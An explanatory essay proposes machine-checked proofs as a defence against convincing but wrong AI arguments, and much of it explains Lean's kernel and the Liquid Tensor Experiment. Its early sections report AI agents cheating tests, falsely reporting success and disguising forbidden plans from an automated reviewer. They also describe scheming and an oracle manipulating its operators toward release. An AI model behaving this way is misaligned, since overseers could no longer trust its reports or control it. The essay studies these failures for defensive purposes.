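# Machine-checked formal proofs as a defence against persuasive but wrong arguments from AI

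## Why a convincing argument from an AI can be wrong

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and a computer checks each step. The best-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to settle doubts about long proofs, and engineers use them to show that a program behaves as designed. Proof assistants are also useful now that AI systems write technical arguments, because people can accept a result with a machine-checked proof without first being persuaded by the AI's reasoning. This matters most where a wrong answer is harmful and hard to notice, and advice on how to build safe AI is one of the clearest cases.

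### The oracle's answer

Suppose that a group of researchers has an AI system more capable than they are, and confines it to answering questions. Such a system is usually called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concludes that even an oracle is hard to control. The researchers ask theirs for friendliness theory, which would explain how to build a highly capable AI whose goals and behaviour are good for people, or for something more modest, a test that separates safe designs from unsafe ones. The oracle returns two hundred pages. The researchers can follow some of them, but others rest on mathematics that would take months to learn, and they would have to take the rest on trust. Trying out the design would not be safe, because a bad one could do damage before anyone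 saw the mistake.

Confinement does little to help here, because the answers still reach people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worry that a skilled enough oracle could use manipulation, feigned benevolence, bribes or threats to persuade its operators to give it more control. They also worry that it could give answers whose side effects lead to its release. The risk is direct when the question is about AI design, because the operators intend to build what the answer describes.

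People already ask AI systems narrower versions of the question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and receive a score from a separate evaluator. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

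Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better than they did on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and a single attempt, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct contest. In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data that brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

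A benchmark decided which of the agents' methods worked, so nobody had to be convinced by their short papers. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claim to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. No such benchmark exists for the claim that a design will stay safe once it is more capable than its overseers, so readers have to judge that claim by the written argument.

### Three sources of error

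An argument from an AI system may be wrong because of an honest mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cite compelling but false mathematical proofs among the errors of current models. They also expect many mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human colleague would make them. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

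A different kind of error comes from training. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, and human raters can only reward what looks right to them. Training tends to remove the errors raters catch. Those they miss survive, and training strengthens any that make an answer more appealing. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without the AI having any hidden plan. Barnes and Christiano (2020) likewise argued in *Debate update* that, for questions with no known answer, almost any scheme of incentives is likely to favour what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model's own knowledge best supports. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures that are consistent with this. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely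 reported success in 29% of samples. Such cases are fairly easy to catch today because the tasks are known to be impossible, but reviewers judging a theory of friendliness would have no such knowledge to rely on.

An AI's argument can also be wrong because the system is deliberately deceptive, strategically pursuing an objective that it conceals. Bowkis and colleagues call this scheming, and set it aside to show how much can go wrong without it. Scheming is hard to recognise from outside. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score, but in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would let it through. The disguises could be deception or a habit left over from training that rewarded high scores. The record of the agent's reasoning makes the intent to mislead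 fairly plain, though nothing in it amounts to a long-term scheme, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Each source of error has its own remedy. A second opinion helps against honest mistakes, at least if it comes from a model with different training data and blind spots. Better training signals help against the pull towards plausibility, and monitoring helps against deception. All of these require some idea of what has gone wrong. The researchers with the two hundred pages have no such idea, because the pages could read the same in all three cases, so they need a defence that works whatever the cause.

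### What persuades readers

The usual safeguard is to have experts read the argument and say whether it convinces them. This works only to the extent that convincing arguments tend to be correct, and the best recent evidence on AI persuasion is discouraging on this point.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human who argued for it. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. AI systems moved opinion further than every group of humans, by 8.2 points over ordinary crowd workers, 5.9 over professional canvassers, 5.6 over the top tenth of a large persuasion tournament, and 4.6 over elite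 debaters, four of them world champions. After the debaters had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

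The AI's advantage appears to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants barely noticed inaccuracy, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

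The participants were paid to take a survey and talked about policy for a quarter of an hour. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. None of them was a specialist working through a technical argument with colleagues, a library and no deadline, so the experiments don't measure the oracle case. The mechanism probably carries over, since two hundred pages of technical claims are also more than a reader can check. Knowledge of the subject offered limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among the better informed.

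### Debate, and the flaw nobody can find

AI safety via debate is based on the idea that another AI system might find errors that a human reader cannot. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question before a human judge. Each breaks its answer into smaller claims, and its opponent attacks the weakest one. The dispute then moves to that claim and the claims beneath it, until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge reads only one path through a tree of reasoning that may be enormous. If a false answer always rests on some false claim, a capable opponent should be able to steer the dispute towards that claim.

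The original work on debate showed that a judge limited to polynomial time could in principle supervise answers to any problem in PSPACE, which complexity theorists believe contains problems far beyond what such a judge could solve alone. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to the larger class NEXP by adding cross-examination. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano then tested debate by having people argue over physics problems before human judges. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be too hard for them. Some dishonest debaters evaded questions, so the organisers imposed a fixed format in which each side had to state its claims. Others changed the meaning of a word partway through the debate, so the organisers let the opponent question a teammate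 who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement, which exposed the change.

One tactic kept working after every change to the rules. The dishonest debater would build a long argument containing a fatal error, without either side knowing where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and it seemed possible to construct one for every physics question they had studied. They observed this in practice but did not measure a rate, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

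Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is known to be composite but that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater shows that a reliable test finds the number composite. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, and is therefore prime. At least one of these claims must be false, and the honest debater knows it. But to say which, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors lie, and finding them is a problem that has defeated everyone. All that remains is to insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can insist on exactly the same thing against a perfectly sound argument, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two complaints apart. (This particular case would not fool a good judge, as Barnes and Christiano concede,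 because the honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. With the physics arguments there was no such explanation to give.)

There is also a general recipe. Let F be the false claim. Choose some statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and argue for F by asserting two things:

- A
- A implies F

Since F is false, exactly one of A and "A implies F" is false. The argument can then support A with two further claims, "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A", where B is another statement that is equally likely to be true or false. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. "A implies F" can be supported in the same way using a new statement C, which brings the total to four supporting claims. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every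 further round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024. A judge who checks a hundred of them at random will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time, and a critic who does not know whether A, B, C and the rest are true can do no better.

A reader can agree with every page of a long argument and still be wrong to accept its conclusion, even when nobody is being dishonest, because small chances of error accumulate over many steps. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all hold, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden error, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a reviewer checks 50 steps and finds them sound, the chance of an error among the other 950 is still 61%. For the whole argument to have only a 1% chance of error, the error rate per step would have to be about 1 in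 100,000. Real errors are not independent, and some arguments survive the loss of a step, so these figures are only a guide.

Debaters often can't write everything out in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system may become impossibly long when it consists only of steps a human can assess. Debate was supposed to avoid this problem by exploring only part of the long version, but obfuscated arguments arise when debaters break the problem into parts. Later designs such as prover-estimator debate reduce this difficulty under extra assumptions.

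When an argument is short enough to write out in full, it is more direct to drop the debate and run a checker over the entire proof, as Barnes and Christiano mention in passing. The checker they had in mind was a machine-learning model trained to imitate a human, which might also have a human's blind spots. A proof assistant instead uses a small fixed program, called the kernel, which checks every step however well the argument reads. The kernel catches an error in even one of 1,024 claims, whether it came from a slip, from training or from an intention to deceive.

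The proposal is therefore that people should demand a machine-checkable proof from the AI system instead of judging its argument by how convincing it is.

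## How a proof assistant checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. The rules of its formal language come from type theory, a branch of logic that also underlies many programming languages.

### Statements as types

Programmers use types to prevent mistakes. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that takes a number produces an error if it is given text. Type theory extends this idea to logic, an approach called "propositions as types". A statement is a type, a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type. The statement False, which stands for a contradiction, is a type with no terms, so it has no proof. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* points out that the same language can therefore express definitions, statements and proofs.

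Logical connectives correspond to programming constructions. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. A proof that every natural number has some property is also a function, which takes a number and returns a proof that the number has the property.

In Lean the symbol ∧ stands for "and", and → stands for "implies". A complete theorem with its proof can be as short as this:

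```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h : p ∧ q => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions p and q, "p and q" implies "q and p". The second line is the proof term. It uses three tools that come with Lean's definition of "and", which *Notes on Lean* reproduces. `And.intro` takes a proof of a and a proof of b, in that order, and returns a proof of a ∧ b. `And.left` takes a proof of a ∧ b and returns the proof of a, while `And.right` returns the proof of b. The kernel works out the type of the whole term from its parts:

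1. `h` has type p ∧ q, because the word `fun` introduces it as the input of a function and gives it that type.
2. `And.right h` has type q.
3. `And.left h` has type p.
4. `And.intro` receives the proof of q first and the proof of p second, so its result has type q ∧ p.
5. The whole function takes an input of type p ∧ q and returns a result of type q ∧ p, so its own type is p ∧ q → q ∧ p.

The kernel then compares this type with the one in the theorem's first line. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, treats this comparison as the point where a proof passes or fails. The two types must be "definitionally equal", meaning they are the same once the kernel has unfolded definitions and done any calculations. For example, 2 + 2 is definitionally equal to 4. In `swap` the types match exactly, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

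Now suppose that the author had put the parts in the wrong order and written `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`. `And.intro` receives the proof of p first, its result has type p ∧ q, and the whole function has type p ∧ q → p ∧ q. The theorem calls for p ∧ q → q ∧ p. Since p and q are arbitrary propositions, there is nothing to unfold and no calculation that turns one into the other, so the kernel rejects the term. A human reader might let it pass, because everyone knows that the order doesn't matter, but that is exactly what the theorem is supposed to prove. (The faulty term is a perfectly good proof of something else, namely that "p and q" implies "p and q".)

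### Search, elaboration and the kernel

The term for a serious theorem may be enormous, and hardly anyone writes it by hand. Instead, people write tactics, which are commands that build parts of the term. For example, *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant* proves that P implies P with two tactics. The tactic `intro h` assumes a proof h of P, and `exact h` supplies h as the proof required. Together they produce the term `fun h => h`. More powerful tactics simplify formulas or search through large numbers of possible steps. Like these tactics, an AI system that writes Lean proofs produces a candidate proof for the kernel to check.

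The elaborator comes between the tactics and the kernel, and fills in what people leave out. In the `swap` proof, `And.intro` has two hidden inputs, the propositions it joins, and the elaborator infers that they are q and p. According to an overview by the Lean community, in an expression such as f (x + y) z it may have to work out the types of x, y and z and which kind of addition the plus sign means. It also translates recursive definitions into a more primitive form. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* says that all this work must be complete before the kernel checks the result, because the kernel does not fill in missing details.

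A fault in a tactic can't by itself make a false theorem pass. A tactic that reports success on a false goal still has to produce a term, and if Lean's logic is consistent, no term has that false statement as its type. The kernel works out the term's type, finds that it doesn't match the goal, and rejects the term. This happens even if the tactic's author planted the fault. The kernel also checks the elaborator's output in the same way.

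*Type Checking in Lean 4* uses Aesop, a Lean tool that searches for proofs automatically, to show that a search program can break the rules of Lean's logic and still produce proofs that Lean can check. Aesop's developers found it convenient to define a data type that the logic forbids, so they marked the definition "unsafe", which lets ordinary programs use it but keeps it out of proofs.

This division of labour works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Barendregt and Wiedijk (2005) explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that no general procedure can decide whether a statement has a proof, but a procedure can decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. Lean falls slightly short of this ideal because someone can construct a term that makes its checker run forever. The user then gets no answer, but the checker doesn't accept a false theorem.

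The protection has two gaps. The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, so a bug in it or misleading notation could make the kernel correctly check a theorem the user didn't intend. Tactics are programs that run on the user's computer, so a malicious one could tamper with Lean's record of what the kernel has checked. Careful users therefore export the finished proof and check it again elsewhere.

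### Two ways to keep the trusted part small

Trusting a program to check proofs gains nothing over trusting the proofs themselves if the program is too long. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) recounts a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, an early automatic prover he helped write. For years its code was longer than all the proofs it had ever checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs than the code.

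Robin Milner's LCF, from the early 1970s, introduced one way to restrict how theorems are created. In such a system, theorems have their own data type, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. Each function applies one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write tactics of any length, but the programming language lets their code create theorems only by calling the kernel's functions. Trust therefore rests on those functions and on the language's type system. The computer can discard each step once the kernel has carried it out, which saves a great deal of memory.

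N. G. de Bruijn took a different approach in Automath, which he began in the late 1960s. Automath had no automation, so the user had to write out every detail, and the result was a complete proof object that another program could check later. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the "de Bruijn criterion" if a small, independent program can check its proofs. A proof may fill several megabytes while the checker remains short enough for a mathematician to read.

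Pollack built his account of belief on this second approach. Suppose someone announces a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is too long to read, but the reader can read a simple checker, become convinced that it applies the rules correctly, and then run it on the proof. The checker should not search or use heuristics. The reader still relies partly on personal understanding, but of the checker instead of the proof.

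A proof that involves a long calculation can record every step, which makes the proof huge, or leave the calculation to the checker, which makes the checker more complex. Barendregt and Wiedijk think the second option is acceptable because the basic steps of a universal model of computation are simple. Lean and Rocq both allow the kernel to do calculations.

Among the main systems, Lean and Rocq use dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on a value, as "lists of length n" depends on n. Isabelle and HOL Light usually work in higher-order logic, in which statements can be about functions and sets as well as individual objects.

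| Proof assistant | Logic | Design | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | Higher-order logic | LCF | Fewer than 500 lines |
| Isabelle | Usually higher-order logic, defined inside a general framework | LCF | Larger than HOL Light's |
| Rocq | Dependent type theory | Proof terms, with tactics in the LCF tradition | Thousands of lines, plus a stand-alone checker |
| Lean | Dependent type theory | Proof terms that users can export | Thousands of lines of C++, with separate versions in Rust and Lean |

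The figure for HOL Light comes from Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, which notes that people can check a kernel of that size by hand. Lean's kernel is bigger because it has to handle definitions of new data types, a hierarchy of types and a lot of calculation. Writing a second checker for it is "not an afternoon project", according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, though a capable amateur could do it. Pollack thought Isabelle's kernel was weakened by including higher-order unification, a complicated procedure for solving equations between formulas with unknown parts. He would have moved this into a tactic, where mistakes do no harm.

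A short kernel is easier to inspect, and a well-documented logic with several checkers makes it less likely that one programmer's mistake goes unnoticed. Either approach can still have soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false.

### What acceptance certifies

When a proof assistant accepts a theorem, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms by the rules of its logic. The statement includes the definitions it uses. Acceptance doesn't show that the axioms are true, or that the formal statement means what its author says it means in English.

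Pollack splits a reader's doubts into two questions. A machine can answer the formal question, "Is it a theorem?", but people have to answer the informal one, "What theorem is it?", by reading the formal statement, every definition it depends on and any remaining assumptions. They can skip all the lemmas. For the researchers with two hundred pages from an oracle, this would cut the reading considerably, although they would need to read the rest closely.

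An axiom in Lean is a statement that someone has declared to have a proof without giving one. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, which Lean's *Axioms* describes as known to be consistent:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. It follows that p ∧ q and q ∧ p are equal, although the kernel won't treat them as the same unless the proof invokes the axiom.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one. If 1/2 and 2/4 stand in the relation "same value", for instance, the axiom makes them equal in the collection that results from grouping fractions by value.
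- `Classical.choice` produces a member of any type that is known not to be empty, without specifying which member. Lean uses it to derive the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false.

Anyone can declare more axioms, and Lean can't check whether they are consistent. Declaring False as an axiom lets a user prove that 2 = 5, but that problem is easy to spot. The manual has a subtler example of an inconsistent axiom, a principle called parametricity that programmers rely on in some languages. Suppose a function f can rearrange or shorten a list of anything. Under the axiom, changing every element of a list and then applying f gives the same result as applying f first and then changing the elements.

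In Lean, this axiom leads to a contradiction, even though it sounds reasonable. Excluded middle lets us define a function f that empties a list of numbers and leaves every other list alone. If a list has one element that isn't a number, replacing each element with 42 gives a list of numbers, which f then empties. Applying f first leaves the list alone, and the replacement then gives a list containing 42. The axiom makes the two results equal, so an empty list equals a list with one element, and any statement can be proved from that. The kernel would therefore accept a proof that used this axiom, even though the proof would be worthless.

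People using Lean can write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. This lets a team sketch a long argument and fill it in later. Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The gap is easy to overlook when it is in another theorem that the proof relies on. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the editor shows double check marks beside a finished theorem even if something it depends on contains a `sorry`.

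The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, reveals such gaps. It lists every axiom the theorem uses, including those it uses through other theorems. Typical output is `[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, some part of the proof is missing. Any other unfamiliar name is an extra assumption that someone has to justify. Some tactics run a compiled program for speed, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded each such calculation as a separate axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce results, requires that a proof use no axioms beyond the standard three. It also covers whether the work proves what its author claims, which no command can check.

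### Two theorems that referees could not settle

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians believed it for years before one of them found a mistake in it. The proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published in 1977 was more than 500 pages long and relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 special cases. Many mathematicians objected that nobody could verify it by hand.

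Pollack suggested how a proof assistant might resolve this kind of doubt. The user first proves that a program correctly tests for some property, then proves that every map is four-colourable if every item on a finite list has that property. Finally, running the program on the list inside the proof assistant makes the calculation part of the proof. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Rocq in 2005. It covered both the written argument and the case-checking, which had previously depended on separate software.

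The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the arrangement greengrocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but couldn't certify all the calculations. Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, using HOL Light for most of the work and Isabelle for one part.

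More readable formal proofs would not have helped much with Flyspeck. In a 2016 discussion of proof checking by Makarius, Paulson and colleagues, Mark Adams observed that Flyspeck's treatment of inequalities depends on highly automated steps, which a reader of the proof script can't follow. Readers therefore have to rely on the checker for that part of the proof.

These cases show that a proof assistant can settle a question that referees could not. They don't show one catching a false result that had fooled the experts, because both theorems turned out to be true. Formalization was also slow. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week of full-time work, roughly ten times as long as writing the page well.

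### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised the best-known objection to machine-checked proofs in 1979. They argued that confidence in a theorem grows only as it survives the work of a community of mathematicians, who read the proof, explain it to others, use the result and look for simpler arguments. They thought a long machine-checked proof gets no such treatment because nobody wants to read it. In a passage that Pollack quotes, they concluded that people must believe such proofs "blindly as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

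They were arguing against program verification, where the objection was strong. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that proofs of a program's correctness tend to be long and boring, and often consist of case after case. People who had to check these proofs by reading them would surely miss mistakes.

Pollack agrees that belief in a proof depends on a social process, but argues that machine-checked proofs go through one too. Different people can recheck the same proof with different checkers on different computers. Experts can referee the checkers, each of which can be used for thousands of proofs, and a community can examine and reuse a shared library of definitions. People no longer have to confirm every step of every proof, but they still have to judge the logic, the checker, the axioms, the definitions and the statement being proved.

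The older process also has weaknesses. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, which takes up about 10,000 pages across scattered papers, relied on some "well-known" results that turned out to be wrong. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) replies to critics that it is generally much harder to get a proof accepted by a machine than by a knowledgeable mathematician. A formal proof tends to include too much detail rather than leave gaps for the reader to fill, as an ordinary proof does. Paulson also notes that some systems, including Isabelle with its Isar language, let people write formal proofs that others can read.

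A recent collaboration shows how well the narrower social process can scale. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) took 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the commutative law, and asked for every pair whether the first implies the second, which made 22,028,942 questions. Volunteers and automatic provers supplied the answers, and Lean checked all of them. Earlier online collaborations had relied on human moderators to review contributions, which would not have been feasible at this scale. Most answers followed from others by general rules, and only 10,657 of the true implications needed a direct proof. The hardest case took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

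The project's participants could accept a contribution without trusting the competence of one another or of the software. But the project's statements were unusually easy to review. All 22 million have the same form, so once people have agreed on how to express a law and an implication, they know what each result means. A theory of friendliness would lack this uniformity, and its readers might disagree about the definitions before they reached a proof.

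Pollack admits that formal proof still differs from ordinary proof in one way, because someone who trusts a checker also trusts the computer that runs it, and this trust rests on physics and engineering. Formally verifying the computer would not remove the need for this trust, because the verification is another long proof that needs a checker. He thinks a fault in the machine is unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof, and he finds it "incredible" that independent machines would make the same mistake. He replies to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that neither kind of proof could ever give absolute certainty, and that formal proof can give more confidence, for more arguments, than reading alone.

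## The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Referees' doubts led Thomas Hales to formalize the Kepler conjecture. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the doubts were the author's own. Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, one of the most respected mathematicians in the world, publicly asked users of Lean in December 2020 to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had recently proved. (The name plays on that of a progressive rock band, Liquid Tension Experiment.)

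According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, Scholze worked out the proof over five days in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. By Thursday only one piece was missing. He finished on Friday, despite a hangover from a night out with friends, because he feared he couldn't rebuild the argument after a weekend away from it. He wrote the proof down in November, and a year later asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, whether a computer could check it.

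Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, was well placed to lead the work, but he worried that he might spend two years on it and then be told by other mathematicians that they already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to say publicly why the check mattered.

### Scholze's reasons

Scholze gave ten reasons, which Commelin later went through in *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a talk on how people come to know that a proof is correct. Scholze thought the theorem might be his most important to date, and being 99.9% sure was not enough because a new foundation for part of mathematics depended on it. Other mathematicians would apply the result without looking at the proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Study groups around the world had worked through the new theory, but all those that he knew of had stopped short of this proof. He thought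 nobody else had dared to look at the details, and he still had "some small lingering doubts".

He also knew he could be persuasive when wrong. In selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for an incorrect solution. Later, his attempted proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, satisfied some top mathematicians before a fatal mistake was found.

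An honest expert had convinced other experts with a wrong argument, and now had a new one that hardly anyone had read but many would rely on. The researchers with an oracle's two-hundred-page argument would be in a similar position, with less reason to trust the author. Scholze's request was also practical, because he could state his theorem exactly, most of the proof used undergraduate mathematics, and Lean's users had already shown interest in the subject.

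### What the theorem claims

Mathematicians usually describe nearness and continuity with topological spaces, which don't work well with algebra. For example, the real numbers with their usual notion of nearness and the real numbers with every number isolated from the others are different topological spaces. Sending each number to itself matches their elements one to one, and the standard algebraic tools for measuring the difference between the spaces don't detect it. Clausen and Scholze replace topological spaces with condensed sets, for which those tools do detect the difference.

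The replacement also has to work for real functional analysis, which studies infinite-dimensional spaces such as spaces of functions. The theorem is about a space of measures M (roughly, ways of spreading weight over a set) and a space V of a kind that functional analysts use. According to the theorem, certain algebraic objects computed from M and V, called Ext groups, are all zero from the first one onwards. The first Ext group records the ways of fitting M and V together into a larger object, and the later ones record more complicated relations of the same sort. If they are all zero, there is only the obvious way to fit M and V together, and mathematicians can do much of real functional analysis by algebra.

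### Where the risk lay

Scholze was worried about Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes. He was confident that the main theorem followed from it. Proving Theorem 9.4 requires bounding the sizes of many quantities through a long series of algebraic constructions, and the constants in those bounds have to be chosen in exactly the right order. The version that Scholze proved by induction has six alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists", and each constant may depend only on what comes before it. If one estimate needs a much larger constant than the author thought, the later choices may be impossible and the argument may fail.

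Checking such a proof by reading is hard because the reader must remember so much at once. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) quotes Scholze as saying that he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof, and that readers probably have the same problem. Commelin had it too, and says in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, another talk about the project, that all his attempts to understand the pen-and-paper proof failed. Commelin made Theorem 9.4 the first target so that the part most likely to be wrong would be checked first.

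### Dividing the work

Commelin spent about a month formalizing the statement of Theorem 9.4 before opening the project to others. He announced it on the Lean community's discussion board in January 2021, in a thread called *liquid tensor experiment*, and said that people could work on two parts of it independently.

The team worked from a blueprint, a written proof much more detailed than a research paper and divided into small lemmas, each linked to its counterpart in Lean. Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded Scholze's lecture notes to produce the *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, Commelin and Massot, 2023). Its first half proves the technical theorem, and its second half derives the main theorem from it. Each half has a graph showing which results depend on which, so contributors could see what remained to be done.

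Lean's `sorry` placeholder let people work on different parts at the same time. Commelin and Topaz give an example from the second half of the project. The team needed to know that condensed abelian groups, the objects in the main theorem, form an "abelian category", a setting in which the usual tools of algebra work. Someone stated this in Lean and wrote `sorry` for the proof. Some people could then use the fact immediately, while others split the missing proof into smaller pieces, each with its own `sorry`, until the pieces were small enough to prove directly. Lean kept track of what was still missing and reported an error wherever two pieces did not fit together.

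Contributors therefore didn't need to understand the whole proof. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, saw a request for help with Gordan's lemma, a result close to his field, and spent a week formalizing it. Scholze answered questions on the discussion board throughout. About fifteen people took part in this stage. Commelin completed the formal proof of Theorem 9.4 on 29 May 2021, less than six months after Scholze's request.

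Deriving the main theorem took another year, because the team first had to formalize much general algebra, including the theory of Ext groups. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) dates the end of the work to 14 July 2022 and names eighteen people who worked on the formalization, besides Scholze. Ben Toner posted the size of the code two days later in the discussion *blogpost*. The code had 90,967 lines, or 72,661 without blank lines and comments, and contained 3,400 lemmas, 136 theorems and 2,360 definitions. It relied heavily on Mathlib, Lean's community library of definitions and proved theorems.

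### What the work changed

The proof was correct, apart from what Scholze called "some usual slight imprecisions". Two of them had worried him. One was a subtle point about how to measure size after dividing one space by another, which left him "sweating a little bit" for a day. The other was in a hypothesis of a lemma. Both needed only small corrections, but Scholze said they were the kind of oversight he had feared when he asked for the check.

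Formalization also simplified the proof. The original used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. When the team wrote down which properties of these resolutions the proof needed, they found that a simpler object, MacLane's Q′-construction, could replace them. *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report by the Lean community, states that the lemma that made this possible had not appeared in the literature, as far as the team knew. The work also answered a question that Scholze's lecture notes had left open.

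The project helped Scholze understand his own proof better. He had not known why an argument about the real numbers had to pass through a more arithmetical object. When he saw how much convex geometry the team needed for Gordan's lemma, he realized that the key step turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex one over the integers. Asked in mid-2021 who understood the proof besides its authors, he answered, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin." Commelin said that Lean had helped his understanding grow gradually.

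De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that nobody reads, explains or simplifies machine-checked proofs. The people who wrote this formal proof did all three, but they did not make the result easy to follow. In January 2023, in a talk also called *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, Commelin was still asking whether there was a proof that people could trust without computer verification.

### Showing outsiders what had been proved

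The team still had to show that the formal theorem was Scholze's theorem. The final statement is in a short file called `challenge.lean`, and its conclusion looks much like the original:

```
∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0
```

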